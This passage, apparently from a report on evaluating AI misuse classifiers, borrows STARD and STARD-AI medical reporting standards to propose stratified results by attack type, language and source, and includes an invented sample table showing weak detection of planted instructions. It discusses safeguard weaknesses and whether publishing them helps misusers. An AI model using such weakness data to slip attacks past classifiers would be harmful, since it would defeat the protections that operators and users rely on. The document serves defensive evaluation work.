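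Leaving out difficult patients can also make a test look more accurate. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, compare studies in which emergency clinicians used ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. One study enrolled every eligible patient in turn and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Others did not, and found a sensitivity of 100% and specificities of 92% to 100%. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that these studies may have excluded complex patients or ambiguous scans. Benchmark developers do something similar when they discard items on which labellers disagree, as Zhao and colleagues did for BabelSafe. Discarding these items makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the benchmark easier.

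Each of these figures is correct for the patients it describes, but applying it to a different spectrum of patients is a mistake.

### Studies with two gates

The largest spectrum effects come from studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call each set of entry criteria a "gate". In a single-gate study, everyone enters by the same criteria, such as having chest pain, and the researchers then find out who has the disease. In a two-gate study, people known to have the disease enter by one set of criteria and people without it enter by another.

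The labels are not a safe substitute for describing the sampling. *Use of test accuracy study design labels in NICE's diagnostic guidance* compares how the labels have been used in reports for NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. One report defined a single-gate study as one that recruits only patients with the disease, which is quite different from what Rutjes and colleagues meant.

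Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues estimated the effect of two-gate designs in 1999, using 184 studies of diagnostic tests. As Pavlou and colleagues report, these designs overestimated performance about threefold. The measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which for a misuse classifier is

diagnostic odds ratio = (harmful items flagged / harmful items missed) × (harmless items passed / harmless items flagged)

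Tripling the odds ratio raises the detection rate by less than a factor of three. A classifier with a 75% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate has an odds ratio of 3 × 19 = 57. If a two-gate test tripled that to 171 and left the false-positive rate unchanged, the detection rate would appear to be 90%. If the test instead inflated both factors by the same proportion, the detection rate would appear to be 84% and the false-positive rate 3%.

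The 95% interval for Lijmer and colleagues' estimate ran from 2.0 to 4.5. A later analysis of 31 meta-analyses, which Pavlou and colleagues also cite, estimated a ratio of 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. Only five studies in that analysis had this design, so the interval was wide, from 0.6 to 37. Two-gate designs probably inflate accuracy, but the amount varies with the test and the choice of controls, so neither estimate can serve as a correction factor for misuse classifiers.

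#### Why a joined benchmark has two gates

A benchmark that joins a harmful dataset to an unrelated harmless one has the same design. It includes the harmful prompts because someone wrote them to request restricted content, and the harmless ones because someone collected ordinary instructions or office e-mails. Few of the harmless prompts look suspicious, so the benchmark has few of the harmless prompts that a classifier is most likely to flag by mistake.

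The choice of datasets can change the result by far more than a factor of three. Fomin's probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench and wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly, so its odds ratio on a benchmark made from these two would be more than 2,000. It detected 42.8% of HarmBench and wrongly flagged 17.4% of the Enron e-mails, so its odds ratio on a benchmark made from those two would be about 3.5. Both benchmarks would consist of direct harmful requests and unrelated harmless text.

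BELLS has a two-gate design, meaning that it selects harmful and harmless cases by different criteria. Its score counts detection of harmful jailbreaks but leaves out harmless requests written in the same jailbreak form.

A single-gate test would take a random sample of real traffic and label every prompt in it. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, finding 200 harmful prompts would require labeling about 200,000. Medical AI developers face a milder version of this problem. Pavlou and colleagues note that these developers still typically begin with two-gate studies because they are more convenient.

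Rutjes and colleagues accept such designs for early investigation of a test. For an overall evaluation, they say that studies recruiting cases and controls separately should resemble single-gate studies as closely as possible. A tester of misuse classifiers could do this by drawing the harmless prompts from the same service, languages and formats as the harmful ones. Xin and colleagues did part of this by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. But a test whose harmless prompts all closely resemble harmful ones would overstate the false-positive rate in ordinary traffic, so it would also need everyday prompts, scored separately.

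### The STARD items that bear on pooling

STARD calls the test under study the index test, the disease the target condition, and the best available method of diagnosis the reference standard. In a misuse classifier evaluation, these are the classifier, misuse and the reference labels. The table paraphrases the STARD items that matter most for pooled scores and gives a counterpart for each in classifier evaluation.

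| Item | What authors must report under STARD 2015 | Counterpart in a misuse classifier test |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 9 | Eligibility criteria, and whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series | Where the harmful and harmless items came from, and how the tester sampled each |
| 10b, 11 | The reference standard in enough detail to replicate it, and the reason for choosing it if alternatives exist | Who or what assigned the labels, under which policy, and why that policy |
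| 12a, 12b | Definition of and reason for the cut-offs of the index test and the reference standard, separating pre-specified from exploratory ones | The classifier's threshold, the level of harm that counts as harmful, and whether the tester fixed both in advance |
| 15 | How they handled indeterminate results of either test | Items with no usable verdict, and items on which labellers disagreed |
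| 16 | How they handled missing data on either test | Items that the classifier never processed or that nobody labelled |
| 17 | Any analyses of variability in accuracy, separating pre-specified from exploratory ones | Results by attack type, harm area, language and source, with a note of which groups the tester chose in advance |
| 18 | Intended sample size and how they determined it | Planned number of harmful and harmless items in each group, and the precision sought |
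| 19 | Flow of participants, in a diagram | Number of items collected, removed and scored, with reasons for removal |
| 21a | Distribution of disease severity in those with the condition | Number of harmful items by attack type, harm area and seriousness |
| 21b | Distribution of alternative diagnoses in those without the condition | Number of everyday prompts, harmless questions about dangerous subjects, and harmless requests in jailbreak form |
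| 23 | Cross-tabulation of index test results by reference standard results | The four counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes, for each group |
| 24 | Estimates of accuracy and their precision, such as 95% confidence intervals | Detection and false-positive rates with intervals, for each group |

The words "for each group" in the last two rows go beyond STARD. Item 17 covers "any analyses of variability", so a tester who analysed no subgroups has nothing to report under it. Items 21a and 21b require reporting the mix of patients, but not how well the test did on each kind. A tester who followed STARD fully could therefore publish one detection rate and one cross-table for a whole benchmark. A failing group would stay hidden, though readers could see from the mix which groups were small enough to fail unnoticed.

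#### Cut-offs and labels

Cohen and colleagues warn that authors who choose the best-performing threshold after seeing the results are likely to report accuracy that later studies can't reproduce. The risk is greatest in small studies. Fomin's best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, which shows how much a tester could gain by choosing one afterwards.

Errors in the reference standard can make a good test look bad. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of chest CT scans for Covid-19 that found a specificity of only 25%. The reference standard was a single laboratory test that can miss early infections, so some of the apparent false positives may have been people with Covid-19. A test can also look better than it is when it forms part of the reference standard, because it is then partly compared with itself. This could happen to a guardrail built on one of the language models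 that labelled the benchmark.

Reference labels can also be missing for a particular kind of item. Doctors often perform an invasive biopsy only after a positive scan, so nobody finds out which patients with negative scans had the disease. If a study includes only the patients who had biopsies, the scan's sensitivity looks too high and its specificity too low. An operator who has people review only flagged prompts creates the same bias. The classifier caught every harmful prompt in the reviewed sample, so its measured detection rate is 100% no matter how many it missed. A flow diagram would expose this by showing how many prompts nobody reviewed.

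#### Results that are neither positive nor negative

Some medical tests give an indeterminate result in up to 40% of cases, according to Cohen and colleagues. Pavlou and colleagues recommend adding a row for these results to the usual two-by-two table. For a misuse classifier, the table might look like this.

| | Harmful items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 38 |
| No usable verdict | 20 | 40 |
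| Passed | 40 | 722 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

Readers can then calculate the rates under any rule they prefer.

| Treatment of missing verdicts | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the items out | 77.8% | 5.0% |
| Count them as passed | 70.0% | 4.8% |
| Count them as flagged | 80.0% | 9.8% |
| Count them all as errors | 70.0% | 9.8% |

Pavlou and colleagues favour the "intention to diagnose" rule, which counts every unreadable result as an error. In a meta-analysis of CT scans of the coronary arteries, this rule gave an AUC of 0.93, while other ways of handling unreadable results gave 0.96 to 0.99. For a classifier, the rule is a worst case, because a real system that always allows or always blocks items without a readable result can't make both kinds of error on them. It is still useful when the tester doesn't know whether the operator will allow or block them.

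#### Sample size and the cross-table

Medical studies are often small. Cohen and colleagues cite a survey of studies from 2002 in which the median number of participants was 118. As an example of better planning, they describe a study of CT scans for growths in the bowel. The researchers expected 12% of participants to have growths of the relevant size and wanted to estimate sensitivity to within about eight points, so they planned to recruit about 600 people. Only the 72 or so with such growths would count toward the sensitivity estimate. A benchmark of 100,000 prompts can contain just as few examples of a particular attack type.

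The cross-table lets readers recalculate the other measures. Cohen and colleagues reproduce one from a study that asked patients with suspected appendicitis whether speed bumps had hurt on the way to hospital. Of the 34 patients who had appendicitis, 33 said yes, as did 21 of the 30 who didn't have it. From these counts, a reader can work out a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 30% and an accuracy of 66%. A reader who knew only the accuracy couldn't work out the other two. Cohen and colleagues prefer actual counts to percentages because authors fairly often miscalculate sensitivity and specificity. A breakdown can reveal other mistakes, such as the swapped column headings in the BELLS paper.

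### What STARD-AI adds

A medical AI system can fail because of its training data, which the STARD 2015 checklist doesn't cover separately. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) extended the checklist to do so in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. They consulted more than 240 people and added or modified 18 items.

*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items. Several of the additions concern the datasets:

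- whether the data came from routine care, a purpose-made collection or an open-source repository (item 11);
- who annotated the data, with their experience and background, and how they did it (item 12);
- the demographic, clinical and technical characteristics of the training, validation and test sets (item 25);
- whether the datasets represent the distribution of the disease expected in the intended population (item 28);
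- for an evaluation on an independent dataset, how that dataset differs from the others (item 29).

Item 25 would help readers spot a shortcut like the one in Tsue and colleagues' mammography model if papers reported the characteristics, including the cancer rate, separately for each source. For a misuse classifier, the equivalent is the number of harmful and harmless items from each source dataset, in both training and testing. Item 29 calls for more than stating that a test set was new. Fomin's probe was never trained on the test datasets, but it detected far fewer direct harmful requests when training also excluded all similar datasets.

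Item 23 of STARD-AI covers any analysis of the system's errors, along with "algorithmic bias and fairness assessments if undertaken". Item 35 covers ethical considerations and fairness in the discussion. The words "if undertaken" leave the same gap as item 17 of STARD 2015, since developers who never compared groups can comply by reporting nothing. STARD-AI also keeps the item on analyses of variability, which still doesn't specify which groups to compare. The completed checklist for one study of a sound-based test gives no page number for error analysis and fairness. It also gives none for sample size, although that item has no "if undertaken" condition.

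### How well researchers follow the rules

Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues (2016) report in *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* that more than 200 biomedical journals had adopted STARD by the time of its 2015 revision. In *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, Prager, Bowdridge and colleagues (2020) found that 74 studies of ultrasound scans by emergency and critical care doctors reported, on average, only 19.7 of STARD's 30 items.

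In *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* (2022), Stahl, Tietz and colleagues scored 114 papers from *European Radiology*, and only 18 (16%) gave the full cross-table. They did a similar study of *Radiology*, which made reporting checklists mandatory in 2016, in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* (2023). The table gives the share of papers that reported each item, using only the 2019 papers for the two journals.

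| Item | Ultrasound studies (74) | *European Radiology*, STARD encouraged (72) | *Radiology*, STARD mandatory (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, and whether planned | 47% | 49% | 70% |
| Indeterminate results | 28% | 6% | 22% |
| Missing data | 34% | 25% | 22% |
| Analyses of variability | 45% | 67% | 78% |
| Sample size | 34% | 4% | 11% |
| Severity of disease | 85% | 86% | 85% |
| Alternative diagnoses | 54% | 67% | 74% |
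| Cross-table | 61% | 19% | 11% |
| Estimates with precision | 92% | 65% | 100% |

Prager and colleagues scored some items in more detail and counted inapplicable items as reported, so their column is not strictly comparable with the other two. They separately checked whether studies stated which analyses of variability were planned, and only 9% did. In the rest, readers couldn't tell a planned comparison from one the authors noticed after looking at the data.

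#### Did STARD improve reporting?

Reporting has improved only slightly since STARD appeared. Bossuyt and colleagues cite an average gain of 1.4 items after the 2003 version (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). At *European Radiology*, which began encouraging authors to use STARD in 2017, the average rose from 15.1 of 29 items in 2015 to 16.3 in 2019. At *Radiology*, the median rose from 18.0 to 19.5 over the same years.

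These comparisons can't show that STARD caused the gains, because reporting might have improved anyway. Prager and colleagues found that studies in journals that had adopted STARD reported about two more items than studies in other journals, but the adopting journals may have been stricter from the start. The best evidence of an effect is for one item, the flow diagram. The share of papers with one rose from 38% to 96% at *Radiology* after checklists became mandatory, compared with a rise from 21% to 50% at *European Radiology*.

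A total score can also hide what authors leave out. While the median score at *Radiology* rose, the share of papers that explained how they handled indeterminate results fell from 28% to 22%, and the share that did so for missing data fell from 31% to 22%. The numbers of papers are small enough that these falls could be chance, but neither share rose. A mandatory checklist seems to work only for the items that someone enforces. Just 3 of the 27 papers from 2019 gave a cross-table, although an editor could check for one as easily as for a flow diagram.

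### Where the medical analogy fails

STARD requires studies to report their recruitment dates because disease severity, referral patterns and test procedures can change over time. A classifier's results can go out of date much faster, whenever misusers find a new technique or the developer retrains the classifier. A detailed report could speed this up by showing misusers which attacks the classifier misses, so that they can switch to those. STARD didn't have to address this risk, because diseases don't change in response to a published sensitivity.

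Harm labels are also more open to dispute than biopsies. A biopsy can miss a tumour, and pathologists can disagree, but there is usually a fact about whether the patient has cancer. Two people can agree on everything a prompt would lead to and still disagree about whether a company should allow it. Psychiatry offers a closer comparison. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, researchers studying depression used a structured interview as their reference standard and justified the choice by citing how well it agreed with other interviews. A classifier tester can similarly report how often labellers agreed under a stated policy, but that agreement doesn't make the labels right for an operator with a different policy.

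Prevalence is also harder to estimate for attacks than for diseases. The share of patients with a disease differs between a family doctor's practice and a specialist hospital, but each can estimate its own share from past patients. Past attacks are a less reliable guide, because an attack that hardly anyone used last month may be common this month, and operators mostly see the attempts that their classifiers catch. A tester therefore can't give a firm answer to item 28 of STARD-AI, which asks whether the data match the intended population. The tester can still report the detection rate for each attack type, and readers can weight those rates by the mix of attacks they expect.

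In other respects, testers of classifiers have an easier job than medical researchers. A benchmark developer can write more prompts for a group that is too small and run every classifier on every prompt, while a hospital can't produce more patients with a rare disease or put every patient through ten competing scans.

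## Stratified reporting rules for AI safety evaluations

Several organisations have published standards for reporting AI evaluations, but most cover what a model can do, not how well a classifier catches misuse. A developer can follow several of these standards in full and still publish a single pooled detection rate for a whole benchmark. A stratified report instead gives results for each group separately, with counts and a measure of uncertainty.

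### What the standards cover

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for the reports that companies publish when they release a model. The criteria apply to benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The summary checklist includes the number of test items, representative statistics such as the mean, a measure of uncertainty, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with people, but it has no item on results by group.

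One of STREAM's example answers comes close to stratified reporting. In it, human graders agreed most on questions of factual recall and least on questions about the risks of a procedure. A tester who followed this example would notice if graders struggled with one kind of question. But the criterion requires only an overall agreement statistic and a note of any disagreement that matters for the conclusions.

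NIST, the US standards agency, has a broader document, AI 800-2, which appears to still be a draft. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. A comment from Princeton quotes the draft's introduction as saying that it "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", although many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness.

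The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), signed by eighteen civil rights and consumer organisations, recommends reporting results separately by protected class (including race, religion, sex and disability) for AI used in areas such as housing, lending and healthcare. The organisations are concerned about discrimination, but their proposal would also expose misuse classifiers that produce more false alarms for one group, as Jigsaw's early toxicity classifier did with harmless comments about gay people.

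Nine countries and the European Union have published joint guidance, *Best Practice*, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it in July. The guidance excludes tests of safeguards, even automated ones such as checks on whether a model refuses harmful requests.

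Some of the Network's advice still supports stratified reporting. It advises evaluators to measure each component of a concept separately, consider worst-case statistics when assessing risk, and keep full logs because a mean score isn't enough on its own. However, an evaluator could follow all of this advice and publish only the mean.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), covers all kinds of evaluation, including jailbreak tests. It recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost every result and describing the languages and tasks in a dataset, but it doesn't call for separate results for each language or task.

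*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a stratified format. Its system collects published results and files each score under five levels: a benchmark family, a composite index, a single benchmark, a "split" within the benchmark, and a metric. A split can be a school subject, a programming language or a risk category. Reuel and colleagues argue that a single score for a whole benchmark "erases the granularity at which evaluation claims are defensible".

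A detection rate for one attack type would fit this format well, with the attack type as the split and the detection rate as the metric. Results for a language that appears in six benchmarks would be harder to find because they would be in six places. The format is also optional, and evaluators can leave any field empty, so a developer who publishes only a pooled score can still have a card.

### What developers publish

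Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, assessed three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM reporting standard. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none.

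Those totals combine the best parts of all three reports, so they overstate how well each one did. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google's at most 5 of 19.

All three reports gave results on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, but they left out different information. Only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores for human experts.

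In OpenAI's result on this test, o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format hid this difference, and a benchmark full of easy attacks can likewise hide differences between classifiers.

Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time, but they studied capability tests, not misuse classifiers. Anthropic's published figures on its classifiers vary in detail. Its figure of over 99% for the new Fable 5 classifier covers a single bypass technique, so readers can't infer how well the classifier handles others. Zhang and colleagues gave more detail by reporting a separate detection rate for high-priority conversations.

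### A minimum stratified report

The following eleven rules are a proposal, not an existing standard. They apply the logic of STARD, the checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, to each group separately. The first seven form a minimum version that requires no new test data, only the classifier's verdicts and a record of which groups each item belongs to.

1. Publish the list of groups before running the classifier, and report all of them. Otherwise the tester can drop a group that does badly or merge it with a stronger one. The list should cover attack type, harm area, language and source dataset, and also conversation length if the classifier screens long conversations.
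2. Give the counts for each group: harmful items flagged and passed, and harmless items flagged and passed. Readers can calculate other scores from these. The report should also say whether an "item" is a prompt, a whole conversation or a part of one.
3. Count items without a usable verdict separately, and say whether the deployed system would allow or block them. Leaving them out can make a classifier look better than it is.
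4. Use one threshold for all groups, and say how the tester chose it. If the tester picks the best threshold for each group, the results describe a system that nobody will run. An operator who really does use separate thresholds, such as one per language, should report those.
5. Give each group's detection rate and false-positive rate with a 95% interval, so that readers don't mistake chance for a weakness in small groups.
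6. State the mix behind any pooled score. A reader who expects different traffic can then recalculate the score with other weights.
7. Put the lowest detection rate and the highest false-positive rate beside any average, and name the groups they come from.

In many benchmarks, the harmless items don't belong to any attack type, so the tester can report them in their own groups, such as everyday questions or office e-mails.

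Reporting every combination of groups would take too many prompts. With ten harm areas, four attack types and ten languages, there are 400 combinations, and testing each with 100 harmful prompts would require 40,000 prompts. Separate tables for harm area, attack type and language require far fewer, because every prompt counts in all three tables. If a tester spread 4,000 prompts evenly, each harm area and each language would have 400, and each attack type would have 1,000.

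Separate tables can miss a failure that affects only one combination. In the test of 4,000 prompts, each combination has ten prompts, so missing all ten would lower the detection rate for that language by at most 2.5 percentage points. A tester who suspects such a failure can write more prompts for that combination and add the combination to the list in advance.

### A fuller report

The other four rules require more data or more labelling. They matter most for classifiers that protect against severe harm, and for developers who claim their product works against all kinds of attack.

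8. Match harmless items to each harmful group. Jailbreaks need harmless requests in jailbreak form, and Thai attacks need ordinary Thai prompts. Without these, a classifier can score well by flagging everything in an unusual form or language. The tester should report everyday prompts separately.
9. Give a measure of spread between groups, such as τ (the standard deviation of their true log odds), and a prediction interval if there are enough comparable groups. The lowest score describes one group, while τ reflects how much all of them differ.
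10. Check the reference labels against human judgement in each group. If the test measures attack success, check the grader in the same way, because a grader that misses harmful answers to one kind of attack makes that attack look weak. This goes further than Bin Safi's recommendations for jailbreak tests.
11. Report results for each group on a dataset from a source that supplied no training data. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the classifier recognises harm or the dataset.

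### A sample report

The invented numbers below describe a classifier that screens prompts for an AI assistant. The tester chose a threshold of 0.70 using separate validation data and kept it throughout. The assistant lets a prompt through if the classifier returns no verdict, so a harmful prompt without a verdict counts as a miss.

| Group | Items | Flagged | Passed | No verdict | Share flagged (95% interval) |
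|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 900 | 873 | 27 | 0 | 97.0% (95.7–97.9%) |
| Jailbreaks | 600 | 528 | 66 | 6 | 88.0% (85.2–90.4%) |
| Planted instructions | 200 | 60 | 120 | 20 | 30.0% (24.1–36.7%) |
| Extraction attacks | 300 | 282 | 18 | 0 | 94.0% (90.7–96.2%) |
| All harmful items | 2,000 | 1,743 | 231 | 26 | 87.2% (85.6–88.5%) |
| Everyday harmless prompts | 10,000 | 50 | 9,950 | 0 | 0.5% (0.4–0.7%) |

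This table covers attack types. A complete minimum report would have similar tables for harm area, language and source.

The pooled rate suggests that the classifier catches about seven in eight attacks, but it catches fewer than a third of planted instructions. A company whose chatbot never reads outside documents might still find it good enough. A company whose assistant reads customers' e-mail would expect many more planted instructions. If these made up half of its attacks, with 20% direct requests, 20% jailbreaks and 10% extraction attacks, the expected detection rate would be

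0.5 × 30% + 0.2 × 97% + 0.2 × 88% + 0.1 × 94% = 61.4%

The table also shows why the tester has to define the groups before seeing the results. Otherwise, the tester could merge planted instructions with direct requests and report that the classifier detected 933 of 1,100 "harmful instructions", or 84.8%. Leaving out the 20 planted instructions without a verdict would have a smaller effect, raising the detection rate for planted instructions from 30.0% to 33.3%.

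The fuller version adds a second table. For the label check, reviewers who couldn't see the original labels judged 100 harmful items from each group. They also judged every matched harmless item.

| Group | False positives on matched harmless items | Harmful labels upheld | Detection on unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 27 of 900, 3.0% (2.1–4.3%) | 97 of 100 | 262 of 300, 87.3% (83.1–90.6%) |
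| Jailbreaks | 108 of 600, 18.0% (15.1–21.3%) | 90 of 100 | 186 of 300, 62.0% (56.4–67.3%) |
| Planted instructions | 4 of 200, 2.0% (0.8–5.0%) | 82 of 100 | 54 of 300, 18.0% (14.1–22.7%) |
| Extraction attacks | 12 of 300, 4.0% (2.3–6.9%) | 95 of 100 | 213 of 300, 71.0% (65.6–75.8%) |

The classifier flags 18% of harmless requests in jailbreak form but only 0.5% of everyday prompts, so it is partly reacting to the form. This makes its 88% detection rate for jailbreaks less impressive. Pooling all the harmless items would hide the difference, since the combined false-positive rate is only 1.7% because most of the items are everyday prompts.

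Doubtful labels don't explain the failure on planted instructions. The reviewers rejected 18% of the harmful labels in that group, which suggests that about 36 of the 200 items weren't harmful. Even if the classifier was right to pass all 36, it detected only 60 of the other 164, or 37%.

Detection is lower on unseen sources in every group. The pooled rate on those sources is 59.6%, which isn't directly comparable with the 87.2% in the first table because the second test has equal numbers of each attack. With the first test's mix of attacks, the rate on unseen sources would be about 70%. Readers can make this correction only because the report gives the counts.

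The four detection rates in the first table vary widely, with a τ of about 1.9. A prediction interval for a fifth attack type would run from below 1% to above 99%, which is too wide to help an operator choose a classifier. The calculation would be more useful for a report on 20 or 30 languages.

### Whether group results help misusers

A public table that names planted instructions as the weak group tells misusers what to try. ISED warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test could amount to giving the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". It distinguishes three audiences:

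- the public, who should get enough to understand the results but nothing that would make misuse easier;
- trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, who can receive more sensitive details under suitable controls;
- the developer or owner of the system, who may need full details of its weaknesses to fix them.

Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of the public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. McCaslin and colleagues don't mark developers down for these omissions.

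Under this approach, a classifier report could keep the full group table private and publish the average, the lowest detection rate and the spread, without naming the weak group. It might also have to omit the group sizes, since a reader who knew the benchmark could use them to identify the groups. Most of the false-positive rates could stay public, because they help ordinary users more than misusers.

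Keeping the table private makes outside checking much harder, because outsiders can't see whether the tester merged two groups or whether the labels in one are doubtful. Outside checking is already rare. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. These figures cover all kinds of AI benchmark, but they are a reason not to rely on a developer's own number for its classifier.

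Secrecy also keeps information from customers. The company with the e-mail assistant needs to know that planted instructions are the problem. A large customer might get the table under a confidentiality agreement, but a small one probably wouldn't.

Secrecy also offers limited protection. Anyone with access to a classifier can try different attacks on it, and researchers have already published detection rates by attack type for commercial products. Broad categories such as "jailbreaks" help a misuser much less than working examples do. ISED recommends as much transparency as possible by default, which seems right for broad groups. The case for withholding a group's name is strongest when the weakness is severe, narrow, hard to discover and not yet fixed. The developer could then publish the name after fixing the weakness.

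### What the rules would cost

The minimum version takes little extra work if the benchmark already records each item's attack type, language and source, because the tester has already run the classifier on every item and a short program can produce the tables. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms filled in by hand duplicate work and have rarely caught on, so their own system extracts most of its information from existing records. Stratified reports could work the same way if evaluation software stored the group labels with each verdict. The Network already recommends keeping complete logs.

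The fuller version takes more work. Checking 100 labels in each of 24 groups requires 2,400 human judgements if no item counts towards more than one group. At two minutes each, that is 80 hours of reviewing, and some groups need reviewers who speak a particular language. Matched harmless items can also be hard to write, because the writer has to copy the form of an attack without its harmful purpose.

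The Network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. For misuse classifiers, the sample report suggests starting with the counts by group, because they reveal the largest failures with almost no work. Matched harmless items come next, because without them a high detection rate may only mean that the classifier flags everything in a particular form. Testers can then check labels, starting with the weakest groups, since readers will question those results. They should say which groups they checked, because correcting labels only where the classifier did badly would make it look better than it is.

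### Readers who want one number

A manager choosing between ten classifiers doesn't want to compare ten tables with 24 rows each, and ranking the classifiers requires some way to combine the results. The rules allow testers to publish a pooled score as long as they also state the mix of groups in it and give the weakest group's score beside it. In the sample report, the headline could read "87.2% overall, 30.0% on planted instructions".

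Two numbers still leave out a lot, and the second can mislead if the weakest group is small or irrelevant to the reader. For example, a plain chatbot doesn't need protection from instructions in e-mails. A leaderboard could therefore let readers set each group's weight themselves, as in the calculation for the e-mail assistant. Reuel and colleagues already show the same results differently to researchers and policy readers, and interactive weights would go further. A vendor could also use them to search for a mix that ranks its product first, but publishing a default mix in advance would make that easier to spot.

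### Training to the listed groups

Once a standard lists the groups to report on, developers will work on those groups. NFHA notes that evaluation frameworks often become targets for optimisation, and ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming. For example, a developer might fix a classifier's weakness in ten listed languages and ignore the same weakness in an unlisted one.

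Some of this effort would be useful. If a developer responds to a poor score on planted instructions by building a classifier that catches more of them, the report has served its purpose. But the classifier might improve only on the test items, or focusing on the listed groups might worsen its performance on unlisted ones. Results on unseen sources can reveal the first problem, while detecting the second requires testing on groups that the developer doesn't know about.

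Independent testers are in the best position to keep some groups secret. ISED proposes that evaluators hold back part of each benchmark and suggests that impartial third parties do this. According to ISED, they may have to withhold a large share, because developers can use published items to generate similar training data. For a misuse classifier, the tester could publish results for a fixed list of groups and add a few secret ones each year. The tester would name the secret groups in the report after the test and replace them before the next test.

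Changing the list of groups makes results harder to compare over time. If a classifier's lowest detection rate falls from 60% to 40%, readers need to know whether the classifier got worse or was tested on a harder group. Keeping most of the list fixed makes results comparable for those groups, and the tester can rerun older classifiers on the new ones.

### Who could require stratified reports

The European Union has the clearest basis for asking companies for stratified results. The Network points out that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results hold under real conditions as well as in the test. If a regulator applied this requirement to tests of safeguards, it could reasonably ask a company that relies on a pooled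 detection rate for the mix of cases in its test and the results for each group.

In the United States, NIST's guidelines on AI evaluation are voluntary. NIST said in January that it expected to write more for other kinds of evaluation, and in November it released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) Uplift studies measure how much AI improves people's performance on a task, so rules on classifiers would fit better in a guideline on testing safeguards. The International Network could also write such a guideline, since it has said that it may later cover the topics it excluded.

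AI companies could report their classifiers' results by group before any government requires it. STREAM cites the safety policies in which many leading developers commit to regular tests for dangerous capabilities. A company could add this reporting to its commitments, and an outside body could check whether it complied.

Research conferences have more power over academic work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, which McCaslin and colleagues describe as perhaps the most successful standard of its kind. Medical journals' experience with STARD suggests that a checklist alone won't be enough. Reviewers would also have to look for the group table and return papers without one.

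Leaderboard operators test every classifier themselves and have all the verdicts, so they can publish each product's counts by group without the developers' cooperation.

Customers can also ask for a stratified report before they sign a contract. A large customer could have the vendor run the classifier on a labelled sample of the customer's own traffic to measure the false-positive rate for its users. The sample would probably contain too few attacks to measure detection, so the customer would still need the vendor's table for that.
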